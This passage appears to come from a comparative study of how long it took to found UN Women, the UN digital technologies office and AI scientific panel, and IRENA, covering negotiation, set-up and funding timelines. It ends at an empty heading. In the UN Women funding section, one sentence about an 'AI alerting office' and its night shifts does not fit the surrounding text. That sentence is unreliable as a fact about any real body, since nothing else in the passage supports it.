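- The Division for the Advancement of Women, in the Secretariat, supported the Commission on the Status of Women, where governments negotiate standards on women's rights.
- The Office of the Special Adviser on Gender Issues, also in the Secretariat, tried to get other UN departments to consider women in their own work.
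- INSTRAW, a research and training institute in the Dominican Republic, had its own board.

UNIFEM was by far the largest of the four and contributed about 90 per cent of the new body's resources, according to *Merging for impact* (2025), a case study by the UN's staff college, UNSSC. *U.N. Approves Long-Awaited New Women's Agency* (Deen, 2009) pointed out that none of the four was led by an Under-Secretary-General, the third-highest rank in the UN. The heads of the UN's agencies for children and refugees held that rank.

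The proposal to merge them came from a panel that Secretary-General Kofi Annan had set up to make the UN's work on development, humanitarian aid and the environment more coherent. The serving prime ministers of Pakistan, Mozambique and Norway chaired the panel. Stephen Lewis, then the UN's envoy for AIDS in Africa, told VOA that women's issues were not on its original agenda. His office published a report in June 2006 criticising the UN's record on women's rights, and campaigners lobbied the panel to take up the subject.

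*Report of the Secretary-General's High-level Panel on System-wide Coherence* (2007), from ESCAP, the UN's commission for Asia and the Pacific, contains the panel's full report. The panel wanted to merge three of the four bodies under an Under-Secretary-General. It left out INSTRAW, which Annan's successor, Ban Ki-moon, later added. One division would work on standards and monitoring, and another would advise governments and run projects. To save money, the new body would share services with UNDP and use the board that already oversaw UNDP and the UN's population fund.

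Annan, who had weeks left in office, backed the plan at once and began the process of requesting the Under-Secretary-General post. WEDO's *Statement on Reforming the Gender Equality Architecture of the United Nations* (2006), which women's groups issued the day the report came out, urged governments to adopt the proposal during the Assembly session then under way. That session ended in September 2007, so the groups were hoping for agreement within ten months.

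### One item in a package

The panel had proposed much more than a women's body. It also wanted UN agencies to work in each country under one leader, with one programme and one budget, and a new board to oversee the UN's development work. Campaigners saw early on that these wider proposals could be a problem, and in January 2007 WEDO's *Women's Demands for UN Reform* asked governments to adopt the proposals on women whatever happened to the rest of the report.

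Governments kept the panel's proposals together and debated the whole report in April 2007. In June 2008, 19 months after the panel had finished, they were still asking the Secretariat for a paper on what form a women's body might take. The following month, the Irish and Tanzanian ambassadors, who were leading the talks, suggested a "package decision".

The ambassadors made the package smaller. In their conclusions, attached to the UN General Assembly's *System-wide coherence* (2008), they set aside the environment, humanitarian aid and human rights, and reported no desire for the new development board. But the Assembly then tied the remaining subjects more closely together. It decided to handle the UN's work in individual countries, business practices, funding, governance and women "in an integrated manner", and to take stock of all of them at the end in a single resolution or decision.

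This gave developing countries a reason to hold up the creation of UN Women. Many of them wanted donors to pay more into UN agencies' general budgets, instead of earmarking money for particular projects, and they wanted more influence on the agencies' boards. Several European governments badly wanted UN Women, so developing countries would have lost some of their leverage on the other issues if they had let it pass alone.

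IPS's *U.N. Women's Agency Remains Politically Paralysed*, a news report from March 2010, quoted Colette Tamko of the women's group WEDO, who accused a few developing countries, including Egypt, Yemen and Cuba, of using the proposed agency as a "bargaining chip". She described this as the unofficial reason for the delay. Japan and Russia were also asking for more details before they would go ahead.

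The countries she criticised could reasonably answer that creating the women's body first would change the agreed procedure. The Assembly had decided in 2008 to treat these reforms together, and in 2009 it repeated that it wanted progress "in all areas".

Some governments also had doubts about the body itself. Charlotte Bunch, who helped lead the GEAR campaign, a coalition of more than 300 non-governmental organizations, told VOA that Japan, Germany and the United States worried about the cost, and that other governments feared the agency would come into their countries and tell them what to do. Lewis put Egypt, Sudan and Pakistan among the governments that feared interference, even though Pakistan's prime minister had co-chaired the panel. In March 2010 the British minister for women, Harriet Harman, still felt she had to deny that the North was imposing the agency on the South.

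### Who would control it

Governments disagreed most visibly about the board. The European Union wanted to give UN Women its own segment of the existing board for UNDP and the population fund, which would have been cheaper and kept UN Women close to the agencies it had to work with. The Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries, and the Non-Aligned Movement wanted a separate board. They got one, but with seats reserved for large donors. The EU said on the day of the vote that it still preferred its own proposal.

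Governments also argued over how much power UN Women would have over the rest of the UN. They agreed that it should "promote" accountability on gender equality across the system, and UNSSC reports that they deliberately avoided the word "ensure". Like UNAIDS, UN Women could not command other agencies.

Supporters of the smaller bodies worried that UNIFEM would absorb them. Latin American governments valued INSTRAW, for example, and governments active in the Commission on the Status of Women supported the Division for the Advancement of Women. UNIFEM's name and logo were therefore unacceptable for the new body, although many UNIFEM staff wanted to keep them.

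Funding was easier to agree on, at least formally. Much as with UNEP, the regular budget would pay for work on policy and standards, and voluntary contributions would pay for projects.

### How it finally passed

Governments never separated the proposal from the other reforms. The Assembly created UN Women in one part of a resolution that covered six subjects, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Consensus Text on System-Wide Coherence, Establishing Composite Entity* (2010). It could do so because governments had by then found enough to agree on in the other five.

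Most of those agreements were modest. UN agencies would report every year on the trust funds they managed for groups of donors, and their boards would hold informal meetings to coordinate their work. Developing countries won a promise to examine the minimum general funding each agency needed, and a request that boards make it easier for officials from developing countries to take part. None of this forced donors to pay more, but developing countries could say that the package contained something for them.

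The Assembly's president, Ali Treki of Libya, had aimed to finish by June 2010. Near the end, India's ambassador brought his colleagues together to resolve some of the hardest points. Norway wanted the new body running before a summit on development that September. The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 2 July, days after Treki's target.

The package probably accounted for a large part of the 44 months, because the plan for a women's body was further along than the other reforms. But governments still had to choose a structure, a board and a source of money, and they would have argued about those even without the package. In July 2008 the Irish and Tanzanian ambassadors thought the Assembly could choose a basic design by September and work out the details over the next session. On that schedule the agreement would still have taken about 34 months, although the package had already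 taken up much of that time.

### Was 44 months slow?

When the General Assembly backed the merger in principle in 2009, Oxfam's Daniela Rosche called it "deplorable" that some governments had weakened the text at the last minute by deleting any reference to the new body's mandate. The GEAR campaign wanted the body running by March 2010. That month, activists at a UN meeting on women circulated a spoof newspaper announcing that the UN had created the agency and was already attracting donors. Rosche complained to IPS that the process had been "going on forever".

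In early 2011, after UN Women opened, Bunch and Lewis told VOA that its creation had been comparatively fast. Lewis said that three to five years would be extraordinary by UN standards, and he doubted that the UN would create another agency in the next 50 years.

Lewis judged the delay generously, after it was over and by a low standard. Governments and agencies had agreed on UNAIDS in 14 months. He was right that many proposals do worse, as the French plan for a UN Environment Organization did, but 44 months still looks slow for a proposal that the panel, two Secretaries-General and most governments supported.

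### What merging saved

UN officials could open UN Women in six months because they built it on UNIFEM, which already had staff, projects, offices and donors. Ban put his deputy, Asha-Rose Migiro, in charge of the transition on the day of the vote, so the work did not have to wait for Bachelet.

The resolution dissolved UNIFEM immediately, six months before its replacement, UN Women, was due to open. Moez Doraid, a senior UNIFEM official, had negotiated a clause that kept existing arrangements in force until UN Women replaced them. Without that clause, projects could have lost their legal and administrative basis halfway through.

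Placing the staff also went fairly smoothly. Managers moved people directly into jobs that had not changed and opened senior or new posts to competition. UNSSC reports that more than 90 per cent of staff found a place in UN Women. The handover from WHO's AIDS programme was harder on staff. Governments had promised that UN Women would be a larger organization, which helped because few people needed to fear that the merger was a way to cut jobs.

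The six months slightly understate the set-up time, because staff had begun preparing before the vote, while governments were still negotiating. Ban thanked all four bodies for that work on 2 July. UNEP's set-up also began during negotiations, but at UN Women the early work came with about two years of uncertainty for the people involved.

### What merging did not solve

UNIFEM's staff were used to running projects and campaigning, while the two Secretariat offices focused on policy and negotiations. Some staff kept using their old logos or resisted the new reporting lines. Managers held retreats and listening sessions and set up mixed teams, but it is hard to tell from UNSSC's study how well these worked.

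The four bodies that merged into UN Women had different contracts, budgets and financial systems, and UN Women had to run some of them side by side in its early years. Some staff stayed on their old contracts. Converting a single existing office, as the UN later did for digital technologies, avoids most of these problems.

The merger also added little to UN Women's presence in the field. Most of that presence came from UNIFEM, and adding two headquarters offices and a research institute could not create a network of country offices, which would take new money and staff. Other agencies also kept their own programmes for women, and a UN review in 2023 still found the system fragmented.

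UNSSC estimates that the whole merger, from early planning in 2008 to working as one organization, took five years or more. By that measure, build-up lasted until at least 2013, two years after UN Women opened, rather than ending when it reached a strategic plan at six months. The study's dates are rough because it relies on interviews from 2025, and only one of its five interviewees, Doraid, had worked on this merger. It also gives the wrong year for the panel's report. But two years is more believable than six months, because UN Women was still running several administrative systems.

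### A mandate without the money

UN Women's target budget was about $500 million a year, twice the combined budget of the four bodies it replaced (Mungcal, 2010, *UN Establishes New Gender Entity*). The GEAR campaign had asked for about $1 billion. Most of the $500 million had to come from voluntary contributions, and Ban acknowledged on the day of the vote that the financial crisis had left governments short of money.

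At the board's first meeting, in January 2011, governments were enthusiastic but pledged no significant new money, Bunch said in Global Issues' *U.N.'s New Agency for Women Readies for Takeoff*. The governments wanted to see a detailed strategic plan first. The request was reasonable, but UN Women needed money to write the plan and start carrying it out. It therefore began work with a much larger mandate than the bodies it had replaced, but roughly the same resources.

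A shortage like this would do more damage to an AI alerting office, because the office could not postpone its night shifts the way UN Women could cut or delay projects.

UN Women's yearly spending eventually grew from about $200 million in 2010, the year of the merger, to $650 million in 2024, according to UNSSC. If spending had risen at a steady rate, it would have passed the original $500 million target in about 2021, a decade after UN Women opened. After adjusting for US inflation, however, the 2024 figure is worth about $450 million in 2010 money, which is still below the target.

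## The UN's digital technologies office and AI panel, 2018–2026

The UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies advises UN leaders on technology and coordinates UN agencies' work on it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence is a group of 40 experts who assess research on AI for governments. Both come from the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation that the General Assembly adopted on 22 September 2024. The office opened 101 days after the adoption, and the Panel's members started their terms almost 17 months after it.

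| Step | Office | Panel |
|---|---|---|
| A draft of the Compact proposes it | 1 April 2024 | 1 April 2024 |
| The Assembly adopts the Compact | 22 September 2024 | 22 September 2024 |
| The Assembly creates it | 24 December 2024 | 26 August 2025 |
| It opens | 1 January 2025 | 12 February 2026 |
| It first does its job | by 4 February 2026 | by 6 July 2026 |

On these dates, agreement took almost nine months for the office and 17 for the Panel. Set-up took eight days for the office and five and a half months for the Panel. Build-up took up to 13 months for the office and about five for the Panel. The dates by which the two bodies were working are much less certain than the other dates.

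The mandate dates are also debatable. In the Compact, governments asked only for a proposal for the office and left the Panel's terms to later talks. That is support in principle, as with UN Women in 2009, so the mandate dates here are those of the later resolutions. If the Compact were counted as the mandate for both, agreement time would fall to under six months each, and set-up time would be just over three months for the office and almost 17 months for the Panel.

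### From an envoy to a compact

In 2018 the Secretary-General, António Guterres, convened a panel on digital cooperation and announced, in a strategy on new technologies, that he intended to appoint a technology envoy. The panel reported in June 2019, and Guterres followed its report with a "road map" in 2020. The first envoy took up the post in 2021, according to ACABQ. The post then seems to have had no permanent holder for more than a year, until Amandeep Gill, an Indian diplomat, took over in 2022.

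Guterres called for a Global Digital Compact in 2021, according to *Key milestones* by the UN's digital technologies office (UN ODET). Sweden and Zambia led the negotiations and released a first draft, the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024), on 1 April 2024. The draft already proposed an office in the Secretariat to coordinate digital technology, a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue on governing AI, according to CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, in *Zero Draft for the Global Digital Compact made available*.

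The April draft is the clearest formal proposal for the office. The count for the Panel could start earlier. Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, traces the Panel to a recommendation by the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts that Guterres convened in late 2023. But the advisory body published its final report only in September 2024, days before the Assembly adopted the Compact. By then, governments had been negotiating over a panel for more than five months. The experts may well have influenced the April draft, but counting from their first meeting would add only about six months.

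### Converting the envoy's office

In the Compact, governments asked the Secretary-General to propose an office "building on and incorporating the activities and resources" of the envoy's office, according to the United Nations' *Follow-up and review action 10*. This wording settled most of the new office's design in advance. ACABQ heard that governments had adopted the Compact on the understanding that the envoy's existing work would continue.

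That left details such as the name and location. In consultations before the Secretary-General submitted his proposal, governments asked for a flexible mandate that mentioned "emerging technologies", although the UN has no single definition of the term. They broadly agreed on having staff in both New York and Geneva, and some also wanted a presence in the global South. None of this delayed the proposal for long. The Assembly created the office a year before the UN's target of the end of 2025.

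The General Assembly established UN ODET on 24 December 2024, when it adopted resolution 79/258 without a vote, according to the UN library's record of the UN General Assembly's *Special subjects relating to the proposed programme budget for 2025* (2024). Some UN sources give other dates. The United Nations page on the Compact's follow-up dates the resolution to 31 December, probably because the UN issued the document that day. UN ODET gives 1 January 2025 as the day the Assembly established the office, but its press release on the opening, *A new UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies* (2025), gives 24 December for the decision and 1 January for the start.

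### What was new and what was inherited

The Secretary-General asked for $2.7 million for the office's first year, and the Assembly approved $1.54 million, according to the UN's text of the resolution. The $2.9 million that the UN reported for the Pact for the Future excludes this money. When all the money for the Compact is included, the Assembly approved about $4.6 million of the $8.5 million requested.

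The six posts that moved to the regular budget were those of the envoy, four professional staff and an assistant. ACABQ's staff list from November 2024 shows that all six were already filled. The envoy's office also had three junior experts and two vacancies.

The amount of money barely changed either. Donors had given the envoy's office an average of about $1.4 million a year, and its regular budget was only slightly larger. The office could still seek voluntary contributions, but the Secretary-General did not assume in his plan that existing donor agreements would continue. The main gain was that the office no longer depended on donors to fund its core staff, although the UN's cash shortage meant that even this funding was not fully secure.

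The Assembly turned down the new part of the plan, which was ten posts, including a director's. ACABQ also recommended cutting $115,100 for altering office space, because there would be no new staff to accommodate.

ACABQ's call for a fuller map of the UN's digital bodies was a little hard on the envoy's staff, who had already helped map the field twice. In 2021 they and the UN's economic and social department surveyed more than 40 UN entities and collected over 500 submissions on digital work, and in 2023 the Secretary-General published an overview of the UN's digital forums. But the budget committee's hesitation over ten more people was understandable. The UN already had at least five groups for coordinating its agencies on technology or on policy in general, and officials had to argue that none had a broad enough mandate. The committee suggested reassessing the office's size in the next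 budget, which ended up including heavy cuts.

It is hard to say when the office started working because it inherited its staff and much of its work. Three of its five functions had been the envoy's: advising the UN's leaders, speaking for digital cooperation and hosting policy discussions. The two new ones were strengthening coordination across the UN and helping to carry out the Compact. The earliest clear example of the new work is the review of candidates for the AI Panel, which the office and two UN agencies had finished by 4 February 2026. The office may have coordinated other things sooner, so 13 months is an upper limit for its build-up time.

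### Negotiating the Panel's terms

The Compact's wording on the Panel was, if anything, stronger than its wording on the office. Governments committed to establishing the Panel, according to *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence*, from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency. But they did not decide how many experts it would have, who would choose them or who would pay for it. They asked the Assembly's president to appoint two co-facilitators, one from a developed and one from a developing country, to lead talks on the terms.

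The president appointed the ambassadors of Spain and Costa Rica, Héctor José Gómez Hernández and Maritza Chan Valverde, in November 2024. They chaired the first consultation on 17 January 2025, according to the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *Spain and Costa Rica will act as co-facilitators in consultations* (2025). The digital office had opened 16 days before that consultation.

The ambassadors' first timetable, which the United Nations (2025) circulated in January, scheduled three readings of the draft by 24 April and allowed for more. Governments needed at least five readings, the fifth on 12 May, according to the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*. The ambassadors revised their draft four times.

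The drafts changed most on who would choose the experts. In the first, from March 2025, the Secretary-General would appoint a committee of 20 experts, alongside a second group of 40, according to Hi-Network's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025). The next version had an independent appointment committee, and governments would nominate ten of its members. A new subsidiary body of the Assembly, the "Plenary on AI", would elect those ten and discuss the Panel's work twice a year, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*.

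Governments dropped both ideas and settled on a single panel of 40 members. The Secretary-General would recommend members after an open call, and the Assembly would appoint them. The Panel's co-chairs would answer questions in the Assembly up to twice a year, so the discussions could take place without a new body.

Governments might ignore a panel chosen by the Secretary-General alone, while experts chosen by governments might defend national positions instead of weighing the evidence. The compromise gives the Assembly the final decision but makes it hard for any one government to insist on its own candidate. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) also allows no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation, bars UN employees and requires candidates to disclose conflicts of interest.

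Under the March draft, the Secretary-General would have set up a secretariat for the Panel, according to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*. Under the final text, he is to arrange support "within existing resources and mandates", partly through a working group on AI that ITU and UNESCO run with money from outside the regular budget. The Assembly also encouraged donors to help with costs such as travel for people from developing countries. Relying on existing resources made the resolution cheaper to adopt, but the Panel has to depend on staff who also have other work.

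Governments also kept adjusting the limit on military subjects. In the second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), the phrase "non-military domain" described only the Compact. The third revision, from June, applied the limit to the resolution, and the fourth, from July, also applied it to the Panel's activities. The Assembly kept the July wording, so the Panel cannot assess military AI, even if the risk is serious.

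### The last twelve weeks

On 4 June, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) told governments that they were entering "the final stage of this negotiation", which lasted another 12 weeks. Two weeks after 4 June, Global Partners Digital, a group that works on human rights and technology, welcomed parts of the first revision in *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) but had "serious concerns" about whether the Panel and the dialogue would live up to their promise.

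On 17 July Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández put the fourth revision under a silence procedure, meaning that governments would accept the text unless one of them objected by 1 p.m. the next day. The Assembly adopted the resolution, 79/325, without a vote on 26 August, more than five weeks after that deadline.

According to CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, the main change in the July draft concerned what would follow the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the annual meeting that governments were creating in the same resolution as the Panel. The June draft would have had the Assembly's president appoint co-facilitators for talks on a further resolution about governing AI. In the final text, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue are to seek "common understandings" on priorities instead. Because the Panel and the Dialogue were in one resolution, a disagreement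 over one could delay both. The wider reform package had delayed UN Women in the same way, though the delay here was probably weeks rather than years.

### Choosing 40 people

The Secretary-General then had to run an open call. ITU, UNESCO and the digital office reviewed more than 2,600 candidates for 40 places, Inquirer Plus reported. Guterres announced his list on 4 February 2026, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. This was more than five months after the resolution and eight days before the members' terms began, so finding and checking candidates took up nearly all of the Panel's set-up time.

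The United States asked for a vote on the list, which the Assembly might otherwise have approved without one. The list passed by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She also complained that the selection had not been transparent, although the list included two nominations from the United States. Ukraine supported having a panel but objected to the Russian nominee, who it said managed a leading state-owned bank.

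The US administration changed before the long negotiation settled the Panel's terms and members. In December 2024, the American delegate on the Assembly's budget committee supported the Pact and its annexes, including the Compact, and called them "very significant agreements", the UN reported. The Assembly approved the digital office that month, four weeks before Donald Trump returned to the presidency. American opposition did not stop the Panel, partly because it needed no new money from the regular budget. The delay would have been riskier for a body that depended on American money or data.

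The best opening date for the Panel is 12 February 2026, when its members' terms began, though this is slightly early. The Panel has no secretariat of its own, and its members had yet to elect two co-chairs from among themselves. They also hadn't agreed how to write reports or handle disagreements. The British representative urged them to agree on these procedures and publish them.

### The first report and the Global Dialogue

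The Panel's main job is to publish an annual summary of existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. The Assembly wanted the summary to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the Panel can describe a danger but is not supposed to tell governments how to respond. It issued a preliminary report less than five months after its members started, in time for the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026.

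This is fast for 40 people appointed in February. It helped that they were synthesizing existing studies, so they did not need laboratories or a new system for collecting data. The Panel also had to present its annual report at the Dialogue, and that fixed date must have helped.

But the report was preliminary, and UN ODET describes it as a "common scientific starting point". The next annual report is due for the second Dialogue, in New York on 3–4 May 2027. If that is the first proper assessment, build-up will have taken almost 15 months. The shorter figure seems fairer to the Panel, since governments had an assessment to discuss in July, but it is a weak guide to how long a more demanding service would take to build up.

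The Dialogue is an annual meeting with no members or staff of its own. It lasts up to two days and alternates between Geneva and New York. Governments, companies, researchers and campaigners can take part. Two countries chair each meeting, and El Salvador and Estonia chaired the first. The subjects range from safety and human rights to open-source software and computing power for developing countries.

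Even the Dialogue, a two-day meeting, first met more than 21 months after the Compact. Negotiating its terms took eleven of those months, and most of the rest was spent waiting for the scheduled date. The Assembly had decided to hold a short launch event in September 2025 and the first Dialogue alongside ITU's AI for Good summit the following summer. Sharing a venue with an existing conference saves money and travel, but it ties the meeting to the conference's date.

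When the Assembly reviews the Compact in its session starting in September 2027, it may decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue should continue. The Panel opened almost two years after the first draft of the Compact, and governments could be debating its future less than two years after it opened. The Panel members' terms run until February 2029.

### Why the Panel took longer

Both bodies appeared in the same draft and then in the same agreement, so neither general support for digital cooperation nor the Compact's negotiation can explain the gap. After September 2024, however, governments had more left to decide about the Panel than about the office. The office already had a head, staff, functions and a budget history, and the Panel had none of these. The office's staff worked for the Secretary-General, so there were no seats to share out among countries. Almost every question about the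 Panel affected which countries would influence its findings.

The December budget deadline probably helped the office too. The Panel had no such deadline because it added nothing to the regular budget. But governments finished about two weeks before the Assembly's session ended and a month before the planned launch of the Dialogue, which suggests those dates had some effect.

Still, the comparison has limits. AI was the more contested subject, and the Panel is made up of outside experts rather than civil servants. Governments might have spent months on it even if they had been able to convert an older panel. The office also opened quickly partly because the Assembly postponed the new part, its ten extra posts. If the office had waited for those posts, it would have opened much later, and it might not have opened at all.

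### Three months or six years?

The Assembly asked for a proposal in September 2024 and approved the office that December. Creating it took three months counted from that request, or six years counted from the Secretary-General's 2018 strategy, and either starting point is reasonable.

The three-month figure excludes the negotiations on the Compact, in which governments decided what sort of office it would be. Nine months, from the first draft to the opening, is a better estimate of how long it takes to convert an existing office. UNEP took a similar time and also opened with staff already at work, although governments had prepared for it over several years.

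Six years overstates the delay, because the envoy's office was open from 2021 and did much the same work as its successor. But the years before 2021 matter to anyone who has no existing office to convert. Guterres did not need a General Assembly vote to appoint an envoy, and donors provided the funding, yet he took at least two years to fill the post after announcing it.

Those two years and the nine months add up to close to three years of actual founding work, for an office with six permanent posts. The figure is rough, since part of the two years was spent consulting the panel on digital cooperation, which a Secretary-General could skip to save time. It also leaves out the apparent vacancy before Gill, which would add another year or more if an office counts as founded only once it has a lasting head.

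## IRENA, 1981–2011

The International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), a treaty body outside the UN, advises governments on solar, wind and other renewable energy from its headquarters in Abu Dhabi. Governments and campaigners had tried since 1981 to create a similar body inside the UN, without success. Germany began recruiting governments one by one in 2007, and 75 of them signed a founding treaty in 2009. The agency took another 26 months to start work properly.

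| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1981 | Developing countries call for a renewable energy organization at a UN conference in Nairobi |
| 1990 | Hermann Scheer, a German member of parliament, proposes an international solar energy agency |
| January 2007 | Germany starts talks with individual governments |
| 10–11 April 2008 | Sixty states attend the first preparatory conference, in Berlin |
| 23–24 October 2008 | Governments agree on the draft treaty in Madrid |
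| 26 January 2009 | 75 states sign the treaty in Bonn |
| 27 January 2009 | A Preparatory Commission starts work |
| 29–30 June 2009 | The commission chooses Abu Dhabi and an interim head |
| 8 June 2010 | Israel deposits the 25th ratification |
| 8 July 2010 | The treaty enters into force |
| October 2010 | The interim head resigns, and Adnan Amin replaces her |
| 4 April 2011 | The first Assembly of members takes over from the commission |

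The conference dates come from IRENA. The ratification dates come from the list of parties in the German Federal Foreign Office's *Statute of the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA)*, since Germany keeps the treaty's official records.

### Failed attempts inside the UN

The oil shocks of the 1970s had hit poor oil-importing countries hard. In Nairobi they asked industrialized countries for firm commitments of money and technology, and for an international organization to monitor those commitments. Industrialized countries refused, according to *IRENA and Germany's Foreign Renewable Energy Policy* (Roehrkasten and Westphal, 2013), which draws on interviews with almost 20 people involved in or close to the founding. Oil prices then fell, and most governments lost interest. IRENA traces its origins to Nairobi, but the advisory agency that governments eventually created is quite different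 from the monitoring body that poor countries requested there.

Scheer, a Social Democrat, first wanted a solar agency within the UN. Austria, which had a Social Democratic chancellor, put the idea to the General Assembly in 1990. A UN expert group also proposed an agency, but the committee preparing the 1992 Rio summit left it off the agenda. Scheer blamed existing agencies that did not want a competitor and governments that were unhappy with current UN bodies. About ten years later he published a new plan for an agency outside the UN, because he thought the UN's habit of seeking consensus would let a few opponents block it.

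Scheer then had to persuade his own government. Germany's governing parties included the agency in their 2002 coalition agreement, but the environment minister, a Green, was reluctant to promote a Social Democrat's idea. His ministry also supported turning UNEP into a UN Environment Organization and did not want to campaign for two new organizations at once. Germany hosted a large renewable energy conference in Bonn in 2004, but the governments' declaration did not mention the agency. IRENA's own history says the conference supported its creation, but that support seems to have come from a meeting of 310 members of parliament that Scheer chaired alongside the conference.

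After the 2005 election the Social Democrats held the environment, development and foreign ministries, which made Scheer's task much easier. Germany still tried the UN again. At a session of the UN Commission on Sustainable Development that ended in May 2007, the European Union asked for renewable energy targets with deadlines. The Gulf states, led by Saudi Arabia, resisted, and the chair offered a compromise without targets. The EU and Switzerland rejected it, so the Europeans were partly responsible for the deadlock.

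### Why not the International Energy Agency?

Industrialized countries had set up the International Energy Agency (IEA) in 1974 to deal with oil shortages, and it had worked on renewables for about three decades. Germany, Denmark and Spain, which led the founding of IRENA, were all IEA members. Giving the IEA more money and staff for renewables would have been cheaper than creating a new agency. Governments did something similar for energy efficiency at about the same time by housing a new partnership, with a separate budget, at the IEA.

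However, Van de Graaf argues in *Fragmentation in Global Energy Governance* that IRENA's founders saw the IEA as "captured" by the fossil fuel and nuclear industries and wanted a rival body as a hedge. Their best evidence was the IEA's forecasts, which had underestimated wind power. In 1998 the IEA predicted that the world would have 47.7 gigawatts of wind power by 2020, but the world reached that level in 2004. In 2002 the IEA raised its forecast to 104 gigawatts, which the world passed by the summer of 2008.

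Van de Graaf's argument requires only that the founders believed an industry controlled the forecaster. Bad forecasts do not prove that it did, as many people underestimated wind power. The founders also had commercial reasons to want an agency that promoted renewables, since seven of the world's ten largest wind turbine makers in 2007 were based in Germany, Denmark and Spain. Claude Mandil, who ran the IEA until that year, objected that agencies for a single type of energy turn into lobbyists for it.

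The IEA also posed a practical obstacle because it did not admit developing countries as members. It is hard to say whether governments could have overcome this faster than they founded IRENA. One official told Van de Graaf that they never really considered reforming the IEA.

### Which start date should a planner use?

Agreement took about 27 years counting from Nairobi, or 24 months counting from January 2007, when Van de Graaf says Germany began its talks. Roehrkasten and Westphal place Germany's change of strategy after the UN session in May 2007, which would make it 20 months. Germany first formally presented a concrete proposal at a conference in Washington in 2008. Counting from then would give about a year or less, but would leave out the earlier work of asking governments to support this particular agency.

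A planner who already has a committed government should use the 24-month figure. The 27-year figure is a poor guide to how long negotiations take, because for most of that time nobody was negotiating about an agency. It does show that a reasonable idea without a sponsor can wait years for negotiations to begin. A planner without a sponsor cannot sensibly forecast an agreement date.

### A coalition of the willing

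Germany built a "coalition of the willing", a group of states that goes ahead without waiting for the rest. The founders of the World AI Cooperation Organization have since done the same. Three former German ambassadors sounded out 22 countries in Africa, Asia and the Americas, while environment ministry officials talked to EU members. Germany did not ask the EU for a joint position first, because it expected some members to object.

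Germany also controlled who took part in the drafting. It invited only the countries it considered important or interested to the preparatory meetings, then invited all UN members to the signing. Governments agreed on a text six and a half months after the first conference. The German environment minister, Sigmar Gabriel, wanted to finish before campaigning began for the September 2009 election. His officials had hoped for about 50 signatures.

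Going outside the UN was only part of the reason this went quickly. Germany also asked for much less than it had in the UN. IRENA sets no renewable energy targets and advises governments on policy only when they ask. Scheer had wanted it to help develop technical standards, but governments dropped that during the negotiations. They also decided that it would advise on finance instead of funding projects. A proposal this modest might have had a better chance in the UN as well.

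The treaty makes it harder for one country to block decisions. Under the text in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Statute of the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA)* (2015), most decisions of substance pass unless more than two members object. If members cannot agree on a headquarters or a director-general, they can decide by a two-thirds vote. But the budget needs consensus without the two-member exception, so one country can still block it.

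### A low threshold for ratification

To enter into force, the treaty needed ratification by any 25 states, a third of the number that had signed in Bonn. The first 25 included Liechtenstein, the Maldives, Palau and Tonga. Germany was the only one from the G8, the group of large industrial powers. Eight of the 25 had not signed in Bonn but could still join because the treaty stayed open for signature until it entered into force.

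Set-up took just over 17 months, from signing to entry into force. The 50th ratification came on 28 December 2010, so requiring 50 would have added more than six months, unless governments had then ratified faster.

Urpelainen and Van de Graaf (2015), in *The International Renewable Energy Agency*, found that IRENA's speed of ratification stood out among recent innovations in global governance. Its statute entered into force 17 months after signing, compared with 28 for the endangered-species treaty. But the threshold for entry into force was low, and many signatories were slow to ratify. Spain, one of the three leading founders, ratified only in March 2011. Austria, which had backed the idea since 1990, took until December 2020, and Madagascar until May 2026. Five of the original 75 signatories still had not ratified by then.

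### Working before the treaty was in force

The signatories began setting up the agency without waiting for parliaments to ratify its statute. They had agreed in Madrid to create a Preparatory Commission open to every signatory. It first met the day after the signing, according to *The foundation of the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA)* by adelphi, a consultancy that worked for the German government. Over five sessions, the commission chose an interim head and headquarters, adopted budgets and prepared the agency's rules. A smaller committee did some of the work between sessions.

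IRENA therefore already had a head, an office and a work programme when it became a legal organization on 8 July 2010. If governments had started arranging these only then, the first Assembly could hardly have met nine months later.

The commission's authority was provisional, though. The treaty required the first Assembly to consider its decisions and approve them "as appropriate".

### The contest for the headquarters

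Germany wanted the headquarters in Bonn but left the question open at the signing to give countries that hoped to host the agency, or to bargain over its location, a reason to join. This worked very well. Almost 60 more countries signed by the end of the commission's June 2009 meeting in Egypt, 22 of them on its opening day.

But Germany lost to the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which lobbied hard, especially in Africa and the Arab world, and pointed out that most international organizations had their headquarters in rich countries. The UAE was the first country to ratify, 11 days before the meeting. It offered $136 million over six years, compared with about $11 million from Germany. A development fund in Abu Dhabi promised a further $50 million a year for seven years to finance renewable energy projects in developing countries.

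Only half the EU's members supported Bonn, and France and the United States backed Abu Dhabi. Germany had declined to nominate Scheer as interim head because it feared that would hurt Bonn's chances, so it got neither the headquarters nor the top job. It received a technology centre in Bonn as consolation. The outcome was quite good for the other members, since an oil exporter was now paying much of the cost of a renewable energy agency.

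### A frozen budget and a new head

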